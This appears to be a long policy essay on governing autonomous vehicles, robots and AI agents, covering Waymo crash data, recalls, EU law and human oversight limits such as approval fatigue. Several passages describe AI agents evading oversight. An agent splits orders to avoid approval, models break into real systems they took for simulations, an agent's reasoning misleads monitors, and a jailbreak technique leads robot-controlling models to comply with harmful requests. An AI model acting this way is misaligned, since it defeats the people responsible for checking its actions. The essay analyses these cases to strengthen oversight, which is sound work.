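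Fifty thousand test miles can expose gross faults, but they can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have 0.19 injury crashes per 50,000 miles and an 83% chance of having none over that distance. A driver with five times that injury-crash rate would still have a 39% chance of having none.

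California therefore also requires a safety case for the vehicle. A company might claim that its car crosses junctions safely, break this down into smaller claims about red lights, pedestrians and failed sensors, and support each with tests. A reviewer can then challenge individual claims. The weakness is that the company writes the case, and if nobody thought of a hazard, the case will contain no claim about it for the reviewer to challenge.

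The first international rules for fully driverless systems take the same approach instead of setting a single performance metric, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. A United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must also run a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and controlling risks, and monitor their vehicles in service. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US as supporters of the rules and gives late July 2026 as the date they take effect.

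The forum adopted two texts because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals, and covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheelers. A Global Technical Regulation is for countries, such as the United States, that write the requirements into their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it calls for virtual, track and road tests. Neither text gives a company the right to run a robotaxi service in a particular city. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

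### What Waymo's crash figures measure

Once driverless cars are on the road, regulators rely heavily on crash reports. Waymo uses the reports it must send to NHTSA to compare its cars with human drivers. It counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault, and divides by driverless miles. The human rate comes from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most.

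Over 271.3 million miles to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 expected at the human rate.

The human injury rate is adjusted upward because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so the adjustment increases Waymo's advantage somewhat, but the advantage is large without it. The figure for serious injuries has no such adjustment.

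IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion. Its researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and scrapes that an ordinary driver wouldn't report. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

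These results make it hard to argue that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than people on city streets. They leave other questions open:

- The human benchmark excludes freeways.
- The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
- Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles is too few for firm conclusions about deaths.
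- The software keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted in Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, warns that a car today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles.

Nobody can do this calculation for other companies, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. California's new rules require mileage data, which should close this gap there.

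### Closed lanes, recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes both sets of incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

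Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. In a recall, a manufacturer formally declares that its product has a safety defect and sets out a plan to fix it. Waymo owned all the cars and updated their software between 16 and 29 June, so none had to go to a garage. The new version was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it detected a possible one.

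The fix also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a closed zone. These employees advise or direct cars from elsewhere, and because of them Reimer describes the service as highly automated rather than autonomous. They can guide a car out of a closed zone, but they can't prevent a collision that is two seconds away. California now sets qualifications for them and requires companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, during which a car at freeway speed travels 870 metres.

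Waymo told NHTSA that freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, while Sataua dates the gradual return of passenger rides to late July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem then recurred, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another incident that month, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic and briefly drove on the shoulder.

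On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped all driverless freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its city service continued.

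Ten days later, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported two more recalls. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had apparently fixed with software before filing. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

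According to Waymo, none of the closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or injury. Crash statistics alone would therefore not have alerted a regulator to the danger to construction crews, who work on foot in those lanes, which is why reports of near misses and traffic violations matter. Since July, police in California have been able to issue notices to companies for their cars' violations. Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, points out in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that what happens as a result matters more.

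The recalls made the defects public quickly but did not ensure that the repairs worked. Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. Its cars could pass a stopped bus with its red lights flashing, so it updated them between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now reviewing whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after it.

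California's freeway ban puts the burden of proof on Waymo, because it lasts until the company demonstrates effective corrective action. Critics can object that some passengers will ride with human drivers instead, who may crash more often. This would be a strong objection to a ban on city streets, but it is much weaker for freeways because Waymo's published comparison has no crash rate for human drivers on freeways. The ban is also narrower than closing the whole service, which would have removed the cars from city streets, where the evidence in their favour is best.

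### How a wrong sentence becomes a wrong movement

A robot that takes instructions in words often uses a language model, or a multimodal model that also reads images, as its planner. When someone asks for a cup of tea, the model uses a camera image to write a series of commands, such as "go to kitchen" and "pick up cup". Other software turns each command into a path, and a controller adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second to follow it. The controller checks speed, force and position, but it has no information about whether this is the right cup or whether the tea is too hot to hand to a child.

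Some newer models produce movements directly instead of writing commands first, so a supervisor has no sentence to read before the robot moves. RT-2, an early example from Google DeepMind in 2023, divides the range of each part of a movement into 256 steps and treats the steps as tokens. For an arm with a range of one metre, each step is about four millimetres. The largest version of RT-2 chose movements only one to three times a second, so a separate system has to handle anything that needs a faster reaction, such as stopping for a person.

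The hospital's purchasing agent now directs delivery robots on the wards. A nurse asks the agent to clear the corridor outside room 12, and it tells a robot to push away a trolley. The robot's scanner reliably stops it from running into people. But the trolley holds a drip connected to a patient in the doorway, and the scanner doesn't intervene because pushing the trolley is the robot's task.

### What robot safety tests find

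Many tests measure whether a model will refuse a dangerous request. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 750 tasks in simulated homes, and the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks with detailed instructions. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt and colleagues asked models whether various robot actions were acceptable, and models approved taking away a person's wheelchair or cane.

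Other researchers look for ways around the refusals. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues used one model to rewrite a harmful request until the model controlling a robot complied. They also checked that the reply contained commands in a format the robot could execute. The attack worked on a driving model, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog, often succeeding on every attempt.

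In 2025, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark used hospital injury reports to test models on more ordinary dangers. With the best set of written rules, models matched people's judgements about 84% of the time. Competence at everyday tasks is a separate problem. Also in 2025, Andon Labs had models direct a robot vacuum cleaner to deliver butter around an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people completed 95%.

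Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to robots on sale today. The design of the tests is a more lasting concern, because a refusal test would miss the danger with the trolley in the hospital corridor. The nurse's request was harmless, and only the surroundings made it dangerous. Testers need to pair ordinary requests with changed surroundings, such as a drip on the trolley or a child behind the door, and measure what the robot does as well as what the model writes. They can do much of this in simulation or with dummies, though a frightened patient's reaction is harder to simulate.

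### Machinery rules and the safety-component route

Robot standards deal mainly with physical contact between robots and people. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 to include limits on how hard a robot working beside people may press against different parts of the body. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in warehouses and factories, but not in places open to people who are unaware of the hazards, so it is hard to apply to a hospital corridor full of visitors.

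The EU's Machinery Regulation limits self-evolving behaviour and sets requirements for machines that travel by themselves. Such a machine must either stay in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles nearby. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop it remotely or move it to a safe position. These rules would help if a delivery robot drove towards a patient, but they would help less if it brought the wrong blood to an operating theatre.

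The AI Act's safety-component route was designed to cover AI inside such products. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the listed EU laws and needs an assessment by an independent body. A component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property.

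A camera system that uses machine learning to stop a robot when someone comes near clearly performs a safety function. It is less clear whether the model that chooses the robot's destinations does. The manufacturer could say that a separate scanner prevents collisions, while a patient endangered by the robot could reply that the model's mistake caused the danger. Even if the patient is right, machinery law requires an independent assessment only for certain products, so the manufacturer may be able to do its own assessment. The strictest duties might then not apply to the model, even though it is the least predictable part of the robot.

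Under the 2026 amendments, these duties will come through the Machinery Regulation for robots that count as machinery. The AI Act already treats cars this way, leaving its technical requirements to be added through vehicle law. This approach avoids overlapping assessments of the same machine, but it will protect patients only if the new machinery requirements cover the model that plans the robot's work as well as the sensor that stops the robot.

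### Which tools could work for software agents

Safety cases are the easiest to apply to software agents, because they are arguments about a particular system in particular conditions, and OpenAI has already started to write similar documents. Operating conditions can be applied as limits on an agent's action space. But a car can usually detect rain or locate itself on a map, while Anthropic's models broke into real systems that they mistook for simulations. Limits on software agents therefore have to hold even when the agent misjudges where it is.

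Staged permits need a unit for measuring experience, and even miles driven carry different risks in different places. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The tasks of a general-purpose agent vary far more. A regulator could reasonably require 50,000 supervised refunds from an agent that only handles refunds, but a task count would mean little for an agent that can use a whole computer.

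Remote assistance should work better for software agents than for cars, because a software agent can usually wait an hour for an answer without harming anyone, while a car that stops in a freeway lane to wait for help is a hazard.

Crash reporting depends on people noticing accidents. A collision leaves a damaged car and often a witness or a police report, but a software agent could wrongly delete a record without anyone noticing. One of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months. A reporting duty for software agents would therefore require automatic detection. It would also require a count of completed tasks so that incident rates could be calculated per task, as crash rates are calculated per mile.

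A recall only works if someone can find and update the affected products. Waymo can do this with its cars, and a company can do it with an agent that runs on its own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights can't find or update the copies other people have downloaded.

California's freeway ban also depended on freeways being in fixed, known places, where a patrol officer can see a robotaxi. A regulator that wanted to keep AI agents from opening bank accounts would have to rely on the banks, which would first need a way to tell an agent from a human customer.

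## Human oversight when capabilities combine

The safeguards for vehicles, payments or databases each deal with one capability, but companies usually buy agents that have several. The hospital's purchasing agent now plans months ahead, remembers suppliers, changes stock records, negotiates with other agents and sends robots along the wards. A clerk with the right controls could handle any one of these. Overseeing all of them at once is much harder, because the workload is a product:

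review time = number of actions × time needed to check each one

An agent that follows long plans takes more actions for a human reviewer to check. Memory makes each action take longer to check, because the reviewer has to find out what the agent has learned before judging what it does. If an agent takes ten times as many actions and each takes three times as long to check, the reviewer has thirty times as much work. Tools increase the harm a missed error can do, and the reviewer has less time to find the error when the agent works quickly.

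Suppose the agent orders 40 boxes of gloves from an unfamiliar supplier. When the hospital had only a chatbot, the clerk could check such a figure against the stock list. Now the order depends on a forecast from three weeks ago, a note about a late delivery, and a discount that another agent offered a minute ago and will withdraw in five minutes. The clerk can't tell from the order alone whether it is a good one.

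### Reviewing 600 actions an hour

If the agent takes 600 actions an hour and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each one, full review would take five hours of work for every hour the agent runs. The hospital would need five clerks to do this, although it bought the agent to save clerks' time. It could instead install a filter, which is software that lets routine actions through and holds 2% for a person to check. A clerk would then check 12 actions an hour, which would take six minutes.

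Suppose also that three of the 600 actions are harmful, such as an order for the wrong strength of a drug. The filter holds 90% of these, and the clerk recognises 80% of the harmful actions that the filter holds:

caught = 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16 an hour

missed = 3 − 2.16 = 0.84 an hour

If the agent works around the clock, about 20 harmful actions a day still get through. Even if the clerk never made a mistake, about seven a day would get through because the filter doesn't send them for review.

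Besides saving time, the filter raises the share of harmful actions in the clerk's queue from one in 200 to nearly one in four, and people probably look harder when they expect to find something. But the six minutes of review an hour take up more than a tenth of a job, because a request arrives every five minutes on average, day and night, and each time someone has to put down other work and pick up the context.

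A more cautious filter can let more harmful actions through. If it held 20% of actions for review, those might include 97% of the harmful ones, but checking them all would take the clerk's whole hour. If the tired clerk then recognised only half of the harmful actions, about 1.5 an hour would get through instead of 0.84. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and also finds that, beyond some point, sending more actions to a person makes the system less safe. The hospital would have to find that point by measuring how its own staff perform. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person, and pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the queue grows.

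### Which capability defeats which form of oversight

A deployer can involve people at different points, or leave part of the watching to software:

| Form of oversight | Where it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every step | Short tasks with few actions | Long plans, which produce too many requests |
| Approving only critical steps | Actions with clear limits, such as payments above a set sum | Planning and general-purpose tools, which can reach the same result through steps that look ordinary |
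| Watching and interrupting | Slow work with visible errors | Fast action, in software or in the physical world |
| Auditing afterwards | Work that people can correct later | Tools and machines whose effects nobody can undo |
| Automated monitoring | Large volumes of familiar behaviour | Learning, which can produce behaviour that nobody tested the monitor on |

The three $9,000 steel orders that avoided a manager's approval show how an agent that plans can get around a list of critical steps that require approval. Monitoring an agent as it works fails even at moderate speeds. If the agent takes ten actions a minute and a person needs two minutes to understand a problem, the agent will take 20 more actions before the person can respond.

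Audits can reveal patterns that no single approval would, but random samples often miss rare harm. The hospital's 20 missed actions are spread among 14,400 a day, so a random sample of 200 has only about a 24% chance of including one. Auditors would do better to start from a complaint or a stock count that doesn't match. Automated monitors can read everything, but an agent's reasoning can mislead them, as Anthropic found with monitors that treated Mythos 5's claims about a simulation as true.

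Most deployers will therefore need a mixture of oversight methods. The hospital might have software check every action, ask a pharmacist to approve drug orders that can't be cancelled, and audit the rest. Panai and colleagues add that while one action waits for approval, the agent should pause only the steps that depend on it. It can go on ordering paper while the pharmacist considers a drug order. Once the pharmacist decides, the software should check the dependent steps against current data, because stock levels may have changed. Careful review then holds up less of the agent's work, so the hospital has less reason to cut it back.

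### Approval fatigue

People who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic have both named this approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight. It also warns that attackers could flood a reviewer with requests.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment on the subject. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone proves little, since most requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling the testers which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

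Each tester saw one dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, but these rates come from different people. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six of the commands that people refused, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

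If the hospital's clerk caught 13.6% of the harmful actions in the queue instead of 80%, about 63 a day would get through, not 20. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and nobody had filtered out the routine requests. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. The developer Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't keep them safe, but points to the 11% of commands that the software missed. He also wants Anthropic's wider security claims to be independently verified. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

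Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, so these rates do not measure how many errors they catch. But the difference suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a stream of small ones.

The wording of approval requests also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and requests gave too little information in 31. For example, approving a request to run "setup.py" allows whatever code the file contains, even though the request looks routine. A better request would list the files that the command will change or delete.

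### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

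Anthropic concludes that experienced users are moving from approval to active monitoring rather than giving up oversight. This is plausible, and it is the best evidence against the idea that people stop paying attention. An interruption shows that someone was watching, but not that they caught the errors that mattered. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, but they also did so because it was slow or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder projects, which need more correction no matter who is watching.

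Data from Anthropic's wider customer base show the opposite pattern. There was less human oversight on complex tasks, where people had some involvement in 67% of tool calls, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before using it, which a hospital can't do in the same way with an order for blood.

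The researchers classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible. At that rate, if an agent took 600 actions an hour, a clerk who approved only the irreversible ones would review about five an hour. The share would probably be higher for a purchasing agent, which deals with outsiders all day, but approving these actions individually still looks feasible.

### Errors that look like finished work

People miss errors even when they have time and few things to check, so approval fatigue doesn't explain every missed error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

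Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore nearly useless as a safeguard. Time was a better sign, as people spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Programming skill also helped, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

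A visible failure seemed to make people more alert only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious error, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. These groups are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of a web-browsing agent. With the ordinary display, ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings on aquarium passes gave a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it than with the ordinary display, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident when they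 missed an error. Those who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

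Other medical studies show smaller effects or a net benefit. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 assessments. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the 7% isn't directly comparable with the mammogram results. Time pressure made the errors larger but no more frequent. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. But when the model's wrong advice included a citation, physicians who had been right resisted it only 35% of the time, compared with 92% when it didn't.

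These physicians used advice to make their own decisions, whereas an agent's overseer usually sees a decision the agent has already made and has less reason to work through the problem independently. The bias could therefore be stronger with agents, but the medical studies can't establish that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias's size and persistence vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a deployer can't assume that its overseers will catch the same share of errors as the people in another study.

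### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

In their August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". A machine that handles the routine cases leaves its operator only the rare, difficult ones, and takes away the practice that would prepare the operator for them. The paper reviews earlier research and includes no new experiments.

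The strongest evidence, such as the fall in refusals during Anthropic's coding sessions, covers short periods. Over months, the best evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people as they reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. Comparing each person's earlier and later reviews, it found that approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest.

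As approvals of agent-written code rose, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. This fits declining scrutiny, but reviewers may have approved more because the agents improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly. Reviewers with good reason to trust an agent might also comment less.

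The claim that people lose their underlying skills over years has weaker support so far. Mitchell and colleagues cite users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how well someone supervises an agent. People can also improve. In the programming experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain, but feedback on missed errors is easy to provide and worth trying.

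Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to treat an approval as proof that an action was correct.

Several of their remedies don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. Reviewers can take enforced breaks, rotate between jobs and regularly do the underlying work without AI. They can also record their own view before seeing the agent's. Someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's output should approve it.

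Perhaps the most useful remedy is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security software does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into bag scans. If the hospital's clerk caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 69% and 91%. This estimate is imprecise, but much better than assuming 80%. The planted errors might also keep the clerk alert, though the software would have to cancel any that the clerk approves. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the scores to judge employees' performance.

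### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate: understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, stop the system in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias.

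Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's human oversight requirements suit agents badly. The requirements only work if people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and it is technically possible to stop or reverse its actions. Providers need detailed information about the underlying model to meet these requirements, but the Act doesn't require model developers to disclose enough of it. The Act also requires relatively little of deployers.

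However, there is a reasonable case for the Article. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that it requires a person to be able to override the system, not to be present. Panai and colleagues likewise conclude that it doesn't require approval of every action. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a provider could combine automated checks, approval of irreversible actions and later audits. Anthropic similarly recommends that policymakers ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, rather than prescribe how they do it. One method a law could prescribe, requiring a click for every action, performed worst in the company's experiment.

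The standard's weakness is that a provider could easily claim to have met it. All 1,053 of Anthropic's testers were able to refuse the dangerous command, but 910 approved it. The duty concerning automation bias has a similar problem, because people can be aware of the bias and still fail to resist it. The programmers who missed hidden defects knew that the checks were incomplete. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment admitted using AI carelessly and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

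The word "effectively" could be read more strictly. Technical standards could require providers to test whether typical overseers catch realistic errors at the expected workload, and to publish the results with the instructions for use. Deployers could repeat the test with their own staff. The technology for matching oversight to each action may also be missing. In April 2026, Panai and colleagues found no system that could decide, while an agent runs, how much human authority each action needs.

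The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96%. If each caught only 13.6%, they would together catch about 25%, and fewer if the same errors fooled them both. Adding people therefore doesn't remove the need to give them a manageable job. It can even hide the problem, because an overseer who can't realistically prevent failures may end up taking the blame for them. The legal scholar Fink, cited by Panai and colleagues, calls such an overseer a "liability sponge".

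Companies probably can't avoid these duties by adding a human approver. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't change whether a system is high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and on its page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* the Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

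### When a stop button helps and when it does harm

A stop button is most useful when an agent is repeating a mistake and each repetition adds to the damage. If the purchasing agent is sending duplicate orders, stopping it at once is almost certainly right. But stopping it doesn't cancel orders that suppliers have already received, or halt work it has handed to other agents unless the command reaches them too.

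Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a kill switch needs a trigger defined in advance, which is difficult to specify for agents in unfamiliar situations. This is a serious problem for automatic switches. A person can press a button for a reason nobody predicted, but must notice the trouble first, and the experiments give little reason to be confident that people will.

Stopping an agent midway can also do harm. It can leave records only partly moved to a new system, and in a hospital it can harm patients. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's order for intravenous fluids to a new supplier, and it cancels the old order before placing the new one. If a clerk stops it between those steps, the hospital has no fluids on order, and nobody may notice until a ward runs short. If the agent places the new order first, stopping it between the steps leaves the hospital with two orders, which wastes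 some money but doesn't leave patients without fluids.

Reaching Article 14's "safe state" therefore depends on how designers arrange the work before anyone presses the stop button. They can group steps that must happen together and let the agent finish a group before it halts. They can also offer more than one kind of stop. A pause would block new actions but let a robot finish delivering blood to an operating theatre. Staff would use an emergency stop to halt the robot immediately when it is about to hit someone. After either kind of stop, staff need a list of unfinished work and the authority to complete or reverse it.

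Panai and colleagues recommend that providers document the consequences of both performing and not performing an action, including any time limits. For the hospital, this means deciding which deliveries can wait an hour and who handles the rest. Staff should practise the handover, because after a year of relying on the agent, a hospital may have no one who remembers how to order fluids by telephone.

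The disruption a false alarm causes also affects whether anyone uses the button. A clerk who once halted every delivery in the hospital over an order that turned out to be correct will probably hesitate the next time. If the clerk can pause only the suspicious order and release it a minute later, the clerk has much less reason to wait for certainty.

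## How governance frameworks turn capabilities into duties

A hospital can choose to give its clerk a button that pauses an AI agent and enough time to use it. Whether the hospital is required to do so depends on what triggers a duty. Some frameworks base duties on what an agent can do, while others base them on its purpose, how independently it works, what it can reach or which company built it. A hospital could therefore have many duties under one framework and none under another for the same agent.

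Two papers from 2023 set out the properties that most later frameworks use. Chan and colleagues listed four properties that make a system more of an agent, namely reaching goals without detailed instructions, affecting the world without a person in between, behaving as if it were pursuing an objective, and planning over long periods. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, used a similar list and added seven practices, such as limiting an agent's actions and making sure someone can interrupt it. Neither paper specified how much of a property should trigger which duty.

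### Four scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on four scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy runs from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that needs no oversight at all. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings, goal complexity is how well it can break up a goal and balance the parts, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. They rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
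|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These ratings show why autonomy alone is a poor trigger for duties. AlphaGo and Claude are both rated 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo can only play Go, while Claude can operate a browser.

The efficacy rating combines an agent's impact with its environment, and in effect it adds two numbers. Impact counts for 1 if it is constrained, 2 if intermediate and 3 if comprehensive. A simulated environment adds nothing, a "mediated" one adds 1 and a physical one adds 2. A robot with constrained impact therefore scores 3, the same as a chatbot with intermediate impact. (An agent that can only observe scores 0 everywhere.)

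In a mediated environment, an agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. This definition leaves a gap for software agents, such as one that deletes a customer's record. That agent is not in a simulation, needs no person to carry out the deletion and moves no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude a 3 partly because it can act more directly through other software, but a regulator would need a clearer rule.

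An agent's ratings on these scales suggest which oversight duties should apply to it. An agent with restricted autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Testers can check an agent with a simple goal by comparing its output with its instructions, but an agent that balances many subgoals needs more elaborate methods. The ratings can also change when a developer adds tools or memory, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment. They describe the framework as preliminary and want measurable indices for each scale. Regulators would need such indices before they could penalise a company for rating its agent too low.

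### Autonomy levels and certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) classifies agents by autonomy alone, but defines it by the user's role, which is easier to observe. At Level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At Level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work and can take over at any time. At Level 3, the agent leads and consults the user, who can ask for changes but may have no way to take control. At Level 4, the user only approves certain steps. At Level 5, the user can only observe the agent or use an emergency stop.

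They then propose autonomy certificates, in which an independent body would certify how autonomously an agent behaves. Other developers could check an agent's certificate before connecting their own agents to that agent. For example, a hospital might accept offers only from suppliers' agents that need a person's approval to act. A certificate would have to specify the agent's tools and environment, because Level 4 means something different for an agent that files photos than for one that moves money.

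A useful feature of the levels is that a developer can choose one regardless of the model's ability, but they describe only the user's official role. If a Level 4 user approves nearly every request, as Claude Code's users do, an outsider can't tell from the certificate whether that person is still an approver or has become an observer. The certifying body would need to examine how people use the agent as well as how its developer designed it.

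### Controls for each capability

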